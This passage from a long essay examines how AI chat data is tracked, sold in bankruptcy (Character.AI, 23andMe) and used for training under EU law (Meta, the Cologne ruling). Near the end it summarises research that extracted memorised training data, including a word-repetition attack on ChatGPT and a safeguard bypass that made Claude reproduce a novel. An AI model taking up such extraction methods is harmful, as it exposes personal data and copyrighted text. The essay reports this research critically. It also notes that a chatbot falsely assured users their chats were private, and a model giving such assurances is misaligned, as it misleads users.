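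European law is stricter. A site needs consent before it uses tracking pixels or lasting identifiers, and Cornelißen notes that the European Data Protection Board applies this rule even where the browser sends the data to an advertiser through a server. Consent must be specific and informed, and for health data it must normally be explicit. Tracking that continues after a user refuses lacks consent. Accepting cookies is also weak evidence that a user agreed to share a conversation, because none of the companies explained that this was included. IMDEA Networks' *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* (2026) quotes Guillermo Suárez-Tangil, one of the researchers, as saying that the policies mention trackers and "business partners" but never clearly state that users' conversations are among the data shared.

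Urban VPN could cite its set-up prompt and policy in its defence, which some trackers' owners could not do. But the prompt described the monitoring as protection, and users couldn't accept the VPN without it. Those who had installed the extension before July 2025 weren't asked. Malwarebytes' *Chrome extension slurps up AI chats after users installed it for privacy* (2025) describes the collection as technically disclosed but so far from what users expect that most would never knowingly agree. That is the problem with burying consent in terms, and such consent would almost certainly be invalid under the European standard.

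### Who received the conversations

The recordings show which companies received the trackers' data. Google received more than 40% of the tracker traffic from the general-purpose chatbots, and Google, Microsoft, ByteDance and Meta together received more than 70%. What they did with the titles isn't known. They may have added them to advertising profiles or left them in unread logs. An advertising company can use a title without a person reading it, so the lack of evidence that anybody read the conversations is only modestly reassuring. A chatbot company's own advertising is a separate practice, since it can use a conversation without sending it anywhere.

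For Urban VPN, the purpose is clear but the buyers are unknown. According to its privacy policy, BiScience turns the raw browsing data into "insights" that it uses commercially and shares with business partners. Those partners may have received only summaries, such as how many people ask chatbots about a brand, but the policy's sentence about disclosing the prompts suggests that at least some recipients got the text. Koi names no buyer and doesn't show that any particular conversation was resold, so its statement that the chats were "sold" rests on the policy and on BiScience's business.

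In an earlier case, the security company Avast sold users' browsing histories through a subsidiary called Jumpshot, having collected them with extensions and antivirus software that were supposed to protect users from tracking. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Jumpshot had sold the data to more than 100 companies. Avast agreed to pay $16.5 million, to stop selling browsing data for advertising, and to have the data and any algorithms built from them deleted. The commission can demand a company's contracts and sales records. Koi could read only the extension's code, so it could not trace the conversations after they reached Urban VPN's servers.

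## Chat histories sold in a bankruptcy

A bankrupt chatbot company can openly sell its users' conversations if a judge approves. Character.AI, whose users talk to AI characters that play friends, therapists and romantic partners, is trying to do this now. The company behind it, Character Technologies, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it deals with its debts, often by selling the business.

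### The buyer and what it would get

On 14 November Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the opening bidder, whose offer sets the minimum for an auction. The LLC offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some of Character.AI's liabilities. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the LLC had existed for one day. Character.AI asked the court to keep the name of the bidder's financial backer secret, arguing that disclosure could expose the backer's investment strategy. Judge Brendan Shannon accepted the opening bid on condition that Character.AI name the backer. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) identifies it as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

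Smirks and Pangs then won the auction. The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), put the winning bid at more than $32 million, and The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) put the cash part at $24.7 million. The buyer would get the app, brand, AI models and user accounts. Disney would pay another $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for some of its legal claims, but would receive no user data.

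The original $10 million deal covered the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. It also included IP addresses, location data and the risk scores that Character.AI gave to users it had flagged. The company links each chat to the user's profile, so a buyer wouldn't need the methods used to trace anonymous text.

Character.AI now says that no under-18 accounts, or data associated with them, will go to the buyer. That leaves about 19 million American accounts. The exclusion seems to depend on the user's current age, so a 19-year-old's chats from the age of 15 would presumably go to the buyer with the account. So would the chats of a child who gave a false age when signing up.

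Adults' histories would go to the buyer because it plans to keep running the service, and users would expect to find their characters and old conversations there. The company denies that this is a sale to "a data buyer". Nobody is asking users for consent. Users can now request a copy of their data and delete their accounts, according to Bradbury (2026) in *Private chats could be part of this AI company's bankruptcy sale*.

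The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the $10 million deal. They argue that state law bars the company from selling users' personal information, particularly chats that contain sensitive details or that users wrote as minors. Shannon has not yet approved the sale. The hearing is on 7 and 8 December, and the company hopes to complete the sale around the end of the month.

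### When a privacy policy limits a sale

The American rules on selling customer data in bankruptcy grew out of the failure of Toysmart, an online toy shop, in 2000. Toysmart had promised never to share customers' information, but then tried to sell a database of 250,000 customers. Inside Privacy's *Texas AG Objections to Transfer of Personal Data* recounts that the FTC and most state attorneys general sued. A subsidiary of Disney, which owned most of Toysmart, eventually paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed.

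In 2005 Congress added limits to section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code, which governs sales of a bankrupt company's assets. They work in three steps:

1. The court looks at the privacy policy in effect on the day the company filed for bankruptcy. If the policy didn't prohibit passing personal information to outsiders, these limits don't apply.
2. If it did, the court asks whether the sale is still consistent with the policy. Many policies forbid sharing in general but make an exception for a sale of the business. A sale that fits the exception can go ahead.
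3. If the sale breaks the policy, the U.S. Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, must appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman at least seven days before the hearing. The ombudsman is an independent expert who advises the judge on what consumers stand to lose and how to reduce the loss. The judge can then approve the sale after weighing the circumstances, provided nobody has shown that it would break some other law.

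A judge can also order an ombudsman when the law doesn't require one.

The limits cover only "personally identifiable information". The Code's definition includes names, addresses, email addresses and phone numbers, along with other facts about an identified person that would let somebody identify or contact them. A bankrupt company could therefore argue that chats with the names removed fall outside the rule. Researchers seem to have identified enough of Anthropic's interviewees to make that a weak argument for long conversations, but a court in a hurry might accept it.

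Character.AI argued that it didn't need an ombudsman because its policy allowed the transfer. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, has a copy of a clause under which Character.AI "may disclose certain information" in connection with a merger or asset sale. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* that the U.S. Trustee called the policy "ambiguous". The company had updated the policy on 1 July 2026, while looking for a buyer, and the Trustee asked to see the earlier versions.

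At a hearing on 30 October, Shannon only encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), from the news site anoni.net. The states had secured one by 18 November, as Nguyen (2026) announced in *Keeping Kids Safe* for Oregon's attorney general. The ombudsman, Lucy L. Thomson, doesn't appear to have published a report yet.

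### 23andMe

The closest precedent is the sale of 23andMe, a genetic-testing company that filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. It held the DNA results, saliva samples and contact details of about 13 million customers. Hackers had obtained data on about 7 million people in 2023, and the legal claims that followed were perhaps the biggest strain on its finances, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri's *Memorandum Opinion*. The drug company Regeneron won the first auction with a bid of $256 million. TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit that 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki had set up to buy the business, then outbid it with $305 million.

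Since 2007, 23andMe had said in every version of its main privacy statement that it might sell personal information along with the business, and that the statement would bind the buyer. But until December 2022 it also promised in bold, in a separate notice for Californians, "we do not sell your Personal Information".

The ombudsman, the law professor Neil Richards, thought that everything 23andMe had told customers about privacy, on its website and elsewhere, should count as part of its privacy policy. He couldn't say with certainty that the sale was consistent with those promises, or rule out that it would break state laws. He recommended that 23andMe get each customer's express consent before transferring their data. Failing that, he proposed that the buyer could hold the data but not use them until the customer agreed. His weakest proposal was to tell customers about the sale and remind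 them that they could delete their data.

More than 30 states objected, mostly on privacy grounds. Many settled or stopped opposing the sale, but California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah continued, relying mainly on state laws that require a customer's express consent before a testing company makes certain transfers of genetic data.

Judge Brian Walsh approved the sale in June 2025. He held that only the formal policy in force on the filing date counts, because a court has to decide quickly whether it needs an ombudsman. Walsh accepted that this encourages companies to rewrite their policies just before going bankrupt, but he thought the damage would be limited because he also rejected 23andMe's argument that a permissive policy lets a bankrupt company ignore state law.

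Walsh's rulings don't bind Shannon, and they would support opposing sides in the Character.AI case. Under the first, the July update is the version that matters, but under the second, the states can still argue that their own laws forbid the sale. The federal appeals court that covers Delaware similarly held in 1997 that bankruptcy doesn't override a state's ban on selling certain legal claims.

State consent laws may still be easy to avoid. 23andMe planned to move its assets into a new subsidiary and sell that subsidiary to TTAM. It could instead have kept the data where they were and made TTAM the owner of 23andMe through a reorganisation plan. Walsh noted that the state laws wouldn't have applied to that plan, because no data would have left the company. The plan would have had the same result, but by the company's estimate it would have taken several months and cost $20 million or more.

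### What the buyers promised

The Bankruptcy Code doesn't list promises that a buyer must make. A buyer's promises come from the old privacy policy, from bargaining with regulators, or from conditions in the judge's order. The FTC had been willing to let Toysmart sell its list only with the whole business, to a similar company that would keep Toysmart's promises. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson took the same position on 23andMe, according to Privacy Daily's *23andMe Seeks Appointment of Data Representative in Bankruptcy Sale* (2025). He thought the company could transfer the data, but the buyer had to honour the original terms.

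| | TTAM, buying 23andMe | Smirks and Pangs, in the $10 million contract |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy policy after the sale | The one in force when 23andMe filed for bankruptcy | No commitment |
| Deleting data | Customers keep the right permanently | No commitment |
| Passing the data on | Limits on future mergers and sales; no sharing with insurers | No limits |
| Other terms | A privacy advisory board and two years of identity-theft monitoring | No liability for users' chats before the sale |

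In the Character.AI contract, the seller gave assurances about users' consent and age checks, but these expired when the sale closed, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. The contract also required a court order transferring the data "without requiring any further consent of any third parties" and imposing no duties that the buyer hadn't accepted. The attorneys general had asked for nine conditions on user data, and an earlier template for the contract included none of them.

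Duncan (2026) writes in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* that the buyer would not be obliged to comply with deletion requests. This is probably too broad, since privacy laws in states such as California and Oregon give residents the right to make most large companies delete their data. Users elsewhere would have less protection. The final contract may be better than the one in the table, because the auction has already changed the price and the treatment of minors. The company now says the buyer is committed to its existing privacy standards, but users could rely on that commitment much more safely if it were in the judge's order.

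Nobody outside TTAM seems to have tested whether it keeps its privacy promises. No regulator appears to have announced any action to enforce the privacy terms since the purchase closed in July 2025, which could mean that TTAM has complied or that nobody has looked. Orrick's *State Attorney General Update* (2026) describes a settlement the states reached over the 2023 breach, but that settlement concerns 23andMe's conduct before the sale.

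### Creditors, users and the new owner

A bankrupt company's creditors may have no other way of getting their money back. 23andMe's main creditors were customers whose data hackers had taken, so blocking the sale would have hurt many of the people the states were trying to protect. Delay also costs money, and Character.AI told the court it couldn't afford a much longer process.

Many users also want the service to survive. Character.AI had about 12 million monthly users in October, who spent an average of two hours a day on it. If nobody bought it and kept it running, users would lose characters they had talked to for years. It would be hard to legally require fresh consent from everyone before the sale without losing a large share of the accounts, because many people ignore emails asking for it.

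That argument justifies moving the chats of people who still use the service, but it gives little reason to move the rest. Even if all 12 million monthly users were American adults, about 7 million of the 19 million accounts would have gone unused in a typical month. Their owners gain nothing from the transfer, and most may never hear of it. Richards's idea of letting the buyer hold the data without using them would suit a chatbot. The new owner could ask for permission when a user next logs in, and delete the chats of anyone who hasn't returned after a year.

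The case against the sale is that people told these characters things they might not have told a friend, and the company will now choose who owns those chats largely by price. A seller in bankruptcy is expected to raise as much as it can for its creditors, which favours bidders with more profitable plans for the data. Rijo (2026) reports in *What the therapist bot heard* that the Consumer Federation of America warned the judge that advertising companies and data brokers could exploit the chats. Nothing public shows that Octave Advisors has such plans. Still, Character.AI's users learned the investment firm's name only because a judge insisted, whereas 23andMe's customers knew who Wojcicki was.

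Even if the app, the brand and the models were worth nothing, the winning bid would come to only about $1.70 for each adult American account. The teacher with multiple sclerosis could lose thousands of times that if an insurer or employer learned of her illness.

Users' main remaining option is to delete their accounts, which works only if they hear about the sale in time. About 1.9 million people, roughly one customer in eight, deleted their 23andMe accounts during the bankruptcy. The company admitted that it had fallen behind on deletion requests, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Sale of 23andMe’s Genetic Data*.

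### Chats as training data

A buyer that wanted the chats to train a model would not need to keep the service running, so users' interest in continued service would no longer count in favour of the sale. The buyer would not need users' names either, so the seller could remove them to try to avoid the Bankruptcy Code's limits.

Something similar may already have happened with workplace data. Captain Compliance's *Google Bids $10 Million for Spirit Airlines' Internal Data to Train AI* reports that Google won an auction for the failed airline's internal records. A third party would remove personal information before Google received the records, and Google promised not to re-identify anyone. Mercor, a rival bidder, offered more for the raw data, which it would have anonymised itself. Captain Compliance sells privacy software and is the only source here for these details. If they are right, the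 difference between the two bids suggests roughly how much less data are worth once personal information has been removed.

The law firm Spencer Fane, in *The New Distressed Asset*, points out that users were almost certainly never told that their data might be used to train a competitor's language model. It adds that a bankruptcy sale may not protect the buyer if the collection or the transfer broke privacy law.

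Character.AI already trains its models on users' conversations, and Smirks and Pangs is buying those models, so excluding minors' accounts from the sale doesn't exclude what the models learned from their chats. The states asked Shannon to also exclude models trained on the sensitive data, citing the FTC orders that made Everalbum and WW International destroy theirs. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, wants the judge to pause the sale until he knows how the company built its models. The company told its buyer that it had kept records of where each model's training data came from, so finding out might not take long.

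Withholding the models would greatly reduce the price, though perhaps not to nothing, because the buyer could run the same characters on another company's model. Users would probably notice the difference. A judge may well be reluctant to withhold the models if creditors would be paid less as a result, especially as Shannon, unlike the FTC in its cases, isn't being asked to decide whether the company broke the law in training them.

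### Whether the terms gave permission

If Shannon follows Walsh's reading, Character.AI's business-transfer clause is probably enough to satisfy the Bankruptcy Code. That doesn't settle whether users gave valid permission.

The company told people different things in different places. *Character.AI Chat Sale* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that, according to California's attorney general, the company's privacy policy also contained the words "we do not sell". When users asked the chatbot whether their conversations were private, it told them it would share nothing "without your explicit permission". A character posing as a therapist told testers from two consumer groups that whatever they shared would stay "just between you and me". Character.AI can fairly reply that a chatbot's improvised answer isn't a contract, and that most people know the characters make things up. But asking the chatbot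 was an obvious way to find out about privacy, and users who did so got a false answer from the company's own product.

The clause is best read as permission for a change of owner. A user who accepted it could expect a new company to run the same service under roughly the same rules, as TTAM promised 23andMe's customers. If the judge's order holds Smirks and Pangs to the old policy and requires it to ask before putting the chats to any new use, the sale would be close to what adult users agreed to, at least on paper. Under the $10 million contract, the buyer would have taken the chats without the promises that came with them, which is hard to call authorised. The clause also does little to justify selling chats that an adult user wrote as a child, since a 15-year-old who clicked "agree" was in no position to approve the sale of a conversation about self-harm.

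## Training AI models on users' posts and chats

A company that trains AI models on what its users write already holds the data, so it doesn't have to buy or sell any. The biggest dispute about this kind of reuse is over Meta's decision to train its AI on nearly twenty years of Europeans' public posts on Facebook and Instagram.

### Meta's plan

In March 2024 Meta told the Irish Data Protection Commission, its lead regulator in the EU, that it wanted to train its large language model on adult users' data. On 10 June it announced that training would begin on 26 June. The Irish regulator and several consumer groups objected, and Meta postponed the start. The regulator then asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion on personal data in AI models generally. In its December 2024 opinion, the Board accepted that such training can be lawful without consent, depending on the circumstances.

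Meta revised its plan and announced on 14 April 2025 that it would start training on 27 May. The plan covered everything adults had shared publicly since opening their accounts, including posts, comments, photos, videos and reviews. It also covered their conversations with Meta's AI, but not private messages to other people. Meta notified users in its apps and by email, and they had about six weeks to object through an online form. The 2024 form had asked users to explain how the training would affect them, but in 2025 Meta said it would honour every objection. Users could also keep posts out of the training by making them non-public.

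The Irish regulator did not ban the training. It told Meta to report in October 2025 on how well its safeguards were working.

### The legal test

Purpose limitation requires the new purpose to be compatible with the original one. Under the GDPR, that depends on how closely the two purposes are linked, the relationship in which people provided the data, how sensitive the data are, how the reuse could affect people, and what safeguards the company adds. Sharing christening photos with relatives in 2012, for example, has very little to do with building a chatbot.

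The company also needs one of the GDPR's legal grounds for processing. Meta could have asked for consent, but it relied on legitimate interest, for which the EU's Court of Justice has set a three-part test:

1. The company must be pursuing a legitimate interest, which can be commercial.
2. It must need the data, meaning that no equally effective method would intrude less on people's privacy.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest. This balancing depends mainly on what the processing does to them and whether they could reasonably have expected it.

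Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or sexuality. A company may not process it unless an exception applies, for example because the person has clearly chosen to make the information public.

### The Cologne ruling

On 12 May 2025 the Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer group, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an emergency order against Meta's AI training. The court refused on 23 May, four days before the training was due to start. Because these were emergency proceedings, the court only had to find Meta's factual claims more likely true than not, and it had no time to refer questions to the EU Court of Justice.

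In the judgment, published by the Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in offering an AI assistant adapted to regional customs. On necessity, the consumer group argued that Meta could use anonymised or synthetic data, or train only on people's conversations with its AI. The court found no reliable alternative that would work as well, and refused to set requirements that no developer could meet. It thought that copying text from the open web would be more intrusive, because people would lose the safeguards Meta offered its own users.

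The judges reasoned that anyone could already read these posts and find them with a search engine, so training would rarely cause users new social or professional harm. They acknowledged that a model might repeat personal data and that Meta could delete data from a trained model only to a limited extent. They weighed these risks against Meta's partial de-identification of the training data and users' right to object. Meta also promised at the hearing to leave data out of later training runs if someone asked for it to be deleted, so that the information would gradually fade from its models.

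The court found that users could have expected AI training only for posts made from 26 June 2024, the start date Meta had first announced. Before that, most people had hardly heard of AI training, and Meta's terms banned outsiders from copying data from its sites in bulk. Hamburg's data-protection commissioner, who spoke at the hearing, would have set the date at 27 May 2025. He also distinguished between improving an existing service, which users might expect, and building a separate AI model open to everyone.

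Yet the court also allowed training on the older posts, because their owners could object. It gave extra weight to Meta's interest because EU lawmakers had said, in the preamble to the AI Act, that they wanted Europe to lead the world in trustworthy AI. The judges found that users could not have expected the reuse, but this didn't change the outcome. The objection form was therefore the main protection for people who had posted before June 2024.

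The form doesn't help people who appear in someone else's post, because an objection covers only the objector's own account. Institutions such as schools and nurseries couldn't object at all. If the teacher with multiple sclerosis appears on her school's public Facebook page, or her brother has written there about her illness, her own objection won't keep the post out of the training data. The court recognised this gap but considered the intrusion slight enough to accept.

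Her illness is sensitive data, so the court needed a further argument. She had not made it public herself, and the judges agreed that her brother could not do so for her. They held that the ban on processing such data would apply only once she asked for the information to be removed, by analogy with a 2019 Court of Justice ruling on search engines. heise online's *Cologne ruling* notes that the judges were not entirely sure of this. The analogy is doubtful because people can search for their own names and find links they want Google to remove, but they can't search Meta's training data.

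The court said very little about purpose limitation, the rule that most directly concerns reuse. The consumer group had not made it a main argument, and the court said developers can often still comply with such principles when they operate the AI. The emergency ruling is final, according to the law firm Loschelder (2025), but it doesn't settle whether training a new chatbot on old family photos is compatible with the purpose for which they were collected.

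### noyb's objections

The privacy group noyb sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter on 14 May 2025, arguing that Meta should have asked users to opt in to AI training. It threatened to seek an EU-wide injunction and damages that could run to billions. Malwarebytes' *Meta sent cease and desist letter over AI training* reports that Meta called noyb "wrong on the facts and the law" and said its opt-out was adequate.

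IBTimes UK's *NOYB Threatens Meta With Lawsuit if it Collects Personal Data of Europeans* reports noyb's argument that Meta can't need social media data, because OpenAI and the French company Mistral build better models without access to it. This is a good argument against the claim that training requires users' posts, but a weaker one against the claim the court accepted, that Meta needed them to learn regional customs. Meta's competitors also learned much of their European knowledge from web pages whose authors weren't sent a notice or a form.

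noyb's founder, Max Schrems, also pointed out that the Court of Justice had refused in 2023 to let Meta rely on legitimate interest for personalised advertising. Schrems asked how it could then cover AI training. One possible answer is that personalised advertising requires a profile of each user, while training mixes everyone's posts together and isn't aimed at anybody in particular. That makes the effect on an individual smaller, but does nothing to make the reuse more expected.

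Since then, no court appears to have examined the training in full proceedings. In August 2025 a court in Schleswig-Holstein rejected another urgent application, from the Dutch foundation SOMI. It ruled that SOMI had waited too long for the matter to count as urgent, so it did not decide whether the training was lawful.

### The Digital Omnibus provision

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, proposed in November 2025, would amend the GDPR to recognise developing and operating AI, including training, as a possible legitimate interest. Companies would still have to pass the necessity and balancing tests, and people would have an unconditional right to object, according to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*.

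EU member states opposed the new article on legitimate interest for AI training, then reversed their position. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reports that in February 2026 the EU's data-protection authorities agreed that legitimate interest could cover AI training but thought the article unnecessary. The member states also opposed it in April, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* treated that position as final. Commenting on a later draft in the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026), Denmark complained that without the article it was hard to see any real simplification for AI. The provision was back in the text that the Council agreed on 21 October 2026.

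Under the agreed version, as described in KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a company could process personal data to develop or operate AI on the ground of legitimate interest, without consent. It would still have to pass the balancing test that this ground requires. The training set could contain sensitive data only incidentally, and the company would have to delete any it found. If deletion was technically impossible, it would have to prevent the data from appearing in the model's output or reaching anyone else.

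noyb reads the text very differently. It says companies could assume that their interest outweighs users' rights whenever they use data "in the context of AI", including chats and posts from decades ago and data about people who were never their customers. KIberblick's reading is closer to how the provision is built, since a company that cites legitimate interest still has to weigh it. But noyb's fear about the practical result is reasonable. The Cologne court gave Meta's interest more weight because of a general aim in the preamble to another law, and an article that names AI training as a legitimate interest would be a much stronger reason to do the same.

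The right to object also seems to have become weaker. The Council's text refers to the GDPR's ordinary right to object. Under that right, people may have to give reasons relating to their own situation, and a company with compelling grounds can refuse. The Commission had proposed a right with no such conditions. Meta's promise to honour every objection goes further than the Council's text would require.

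Parliament has not yet adopted a position on the provision or the rest of the package. Stroebele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, described the camps in Parliament as still far apart in early October. In November a coalition including the French human rights league LDH urged lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights for simplification (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026). White reports that Irish ministers, who chaired the Council's talks, defend the whole package as a way to cut costs and help European businesses compete.

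### Chatbot conversations

The Cologne case didn't cover people's conversations with Meta's AI, because the consumer group had limited its request to public posts. The group had suggested that Meta could train on those conversations instead. Yet training on private chats is harder to justify, since the court allowed training on the posts mainly because anyone could already read them.

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read 28 privacy policies, help pages and notices from six American chatbot companies. All six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default.

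| Developer | Trains on chats by default | Way to refuse | How long it keeps chats | Users aged 13 to 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Indefinitely | Accepted; no stated exclusion from training |
| Google | Yes | Yes, but not clearly explained | 18 months by default; 3 years if a person has reviewed the chat | Accepted; trains on their chats only if they opt in |
| Anthropic | Yes, since autumn 2025 | Yes | 5 years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days | Not accepted |
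| Meta | Yes | None clearly given | Indefinitely | Accepted; no stated exclusion |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Not indefinitely | Accepted; excluded from training |
| Amazon | Yes, judging by a notice in the chatbot | None given | Indefinitely | Accepted; no stated exclusion |

(Policies as of May 2025, except Anthropic's. All six developers keep some chats longer, for example for safety investigations.)

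King and colleagues could compare only what the companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. Amazon's written policies didn't mention AI training at all, so that row is based on one notice. OpenAI's rules were spread over at least six documents.

Only Microsoft said that it removes names, contact details and sensitive data from chats before training. Google and OpenAI also have people review some chats, and both warn users not to type anything they would not want a reviewer to see. That warning is of little use to the teacher, who has to mention her illness to ask whether she can keep working. King and colleagues cite a case in which contractors reviewing chats for Meta told journalists that they regularly saw identifying information, and the journalists were able to identify at least one user.

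Until 2025 Anthropic trained on consumers' chats only if they had expressly opted in. In August 2025 it announced that it would train on new and resumed chats, including coding sessions, unless the user refused. It said the data would help it improve its models' skills and detect misuse. Existing users had until 8 October to choose, after which they couldn't use Claude until they did. The pop-up asking them to choose had a large "Accept" button, and the switch that allowed training was already on.

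This was more open than burying the change in revised terms, since every active user saw the screen, but the design favoured agreement. The Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that a pre-ticked box isn't valid consent, so a company using such a switch in Europe would need another legal ground, such as legitimate interest. The Cologne court's reasoning would help the company much less here. A chat about multiple sclerosis contains health data that the writer hasn't made public, and people often ask chatbots about their health, so a company would struggle to argue that its training set includes such data only incidentally.

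Business customers usually don't face this problem. OpenAI, for instance, doesn't train on organisations' chats unless they opt in. King and colleagues describe this difference in treatment as a two-tier system. It also suggests that companies can ask permission first when customers have the bargaining power to insist on it, although companies may be able to do so only because consumers supply so much data.

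### What training leaves behind

A model learns from a text by trying to predict it. The training program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model guesses each token from those before it. The program then changes the weights slightly so that the right tokens become more likely:

new *w* = *w* − *η*∇*L*(*w*)

Here *w* stands for the weights, *L* measures how wrong the guesses were, ∇*L* is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and *η* is a small step size. Each step combines many texts, so one chat barely changes any weight. Later steps obscure that change further, so nobody could find the chat by inspecting the model.

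Models do memorise some texts, however. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) count a passage as extractable if the model reproduces it exactly when given the words that came before it in the training data. They found that larger models memorise more and that repeated text is much more likely to be memorised. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found that models produced a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once.

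The early attacks needed little skill. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues had GPT-2 generate 600,000 samples, picked out 1,800 that looked memorised, and confirmed that 604 were. Some included people's names, phone numbers and addresses. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while it began to output other text instead. With about $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 memorised passages, and about 17% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal information.

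Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated in *How much do language models memorize?* that models like GPT store about 3.6 bits per weight. They tested models of up to 1.5 billion weights, but if the figure also holds for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, its 70 billion weights could store about 250 billion bits. Meta trained it on roughly 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.017 bits per token. Even very good compression needs two or three bits per token, so the model could store less than 1% of its training text.

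That small share can include whole books. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter novel well enough to reproduce passages of 50 tokens at least half the time, though the models they tested had memorised little of most books. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial chatbots, which have filters and training meant to prevent this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced about 96% of the same Harry Potter novel nearly word for word after the researchers bypassed its safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 77% and 70% without a bypass, while GPT-4.1 stopped at 4%.

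A model is more likely to memorise text that appears in many copies on the web, such as Harry Potter, than text that exists once, such as the teacher's chat. The Cologne court reasoned similarly that information about one person, seen once, will probably be lost among the rest of the training data. That is likely but not guaranteed, because GPT-2 reproduced some personal details that had appeared in only one document. A fact that a person repeats, such as a phone number under every advertisement they post, is more likely to be reproduced. A model can also recognise an author's style without reproducing any of their sentences.

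It is very hard for people to find out whether a model was trained on their words. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) built strong tests for this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. Given one text from the training data and one from elsewhere, their tests picked out the training text less than 70% of the time in realistic conditions, compared with 50% for guessing. So a user who suspects that a company ignored her opt-out has almost no way to prove it.

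### Taking a person back out

The only sure way to remove a text from a model is to train the model again without it. Retraining a large model costs many millions of dollars, so no company will do it for one person. A developer could instead train a separate small model on each part of its data and retrain only one of them to delete a text, but a collection of small models performs much worse than a single large one.

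Unlearning methods try to remove the influence of unwanted text from a model with less computation than retraining it. One common method runs training in reverse on the unwanted text, making its tokens less likely, while training normally on other text so that the model keeps its general abilities. Shi, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested eight methods in *MUSE*. Most stopped the model from repeating the text, but they often damaged its other abilities, and performance got worse as removal requests accumulated. With seven of the eight, an attacker could still find strong signs that the text had been in the training data, sometimes because the model had become unusually bad at predicting it.

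Unlearning often leaves the information in a model's weights. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) rounded the weights of models after unlearning, a routine step that lets a model run on cheaper hardware. Models treated with unlearning methods designed to preserve their abilities retained 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before rounding and 83% after it, because these methods change the weights so little that rounding undoes much of the change. Deeb and Roger (2024) found that retraining models on some of the facts they had unlearned brought back most of the others.

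Unlearning therefore gives some protection against ordinary users of a chatbot, but little against someone who has downloaded the weights. Developers also filter what a model outputs. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped responding whenever it was about to write certain names, including Jonathan Turley, an American law professor about whom it had generated a false harassment allegation. Such a filter also affects everyone else with the same name, and it does not change what the model learned.

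Meta's promise in Cologne to leave the data out of later training is useful because companies replace their models every few months. But it does not affect copies of models whose weights Meta has already released, such as Llama. Regulators can order a company to destroy a model, as the FTC did with Everalbum, but that remedy is for a whole unlawful dataset, not one person's request.

### Opting out or being asked

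Developers have a reasonable case for training on public posts unless people opt out. The posts are already open to anyone, trained models rarely reproduce them, and people who object can refuse. Few people answer consent requests, and those who do may not be typical. A model that had seen little everyday writing in Slovenian or a German dialect would serve those speakers worse. Chats are useful in a different way, since they show developers what people ask for and where the model fails.

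Critics reply that an opt-out treats silence as agreement. In a 2025 survey commissioned by noyb, only 7% of Meta users in Germany wanted the company to train AI on their data. noyb has an interest in that result, and people often tell pollsters they care more about privacy than their behaviour suggests. But the survey makes it hard to assume that most users who didn't opt out were happy with the plan.

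The opt-out seems fair enough for posts made after Meta announced its intentions. It is much less fair for a post from 2012, because the person could not have taken AI into account when deciding whether to make it public. Meta could have started with posts from June 2024 onwards and asked permission for the rest. It would have had far less text, but nothing in the Cologne judgment suggests that anyone tested how much worse the model would have been.

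Companies could easily ask users for permission before training on their chats. Users are logged in, and Anthropic has shown that a company can ask every user and wait for an answer. The company would only have to leave the training setting off until the user turned it on. It would lose some data, but a model would learn from what a person wrote about her illness only if she had agreed to it.

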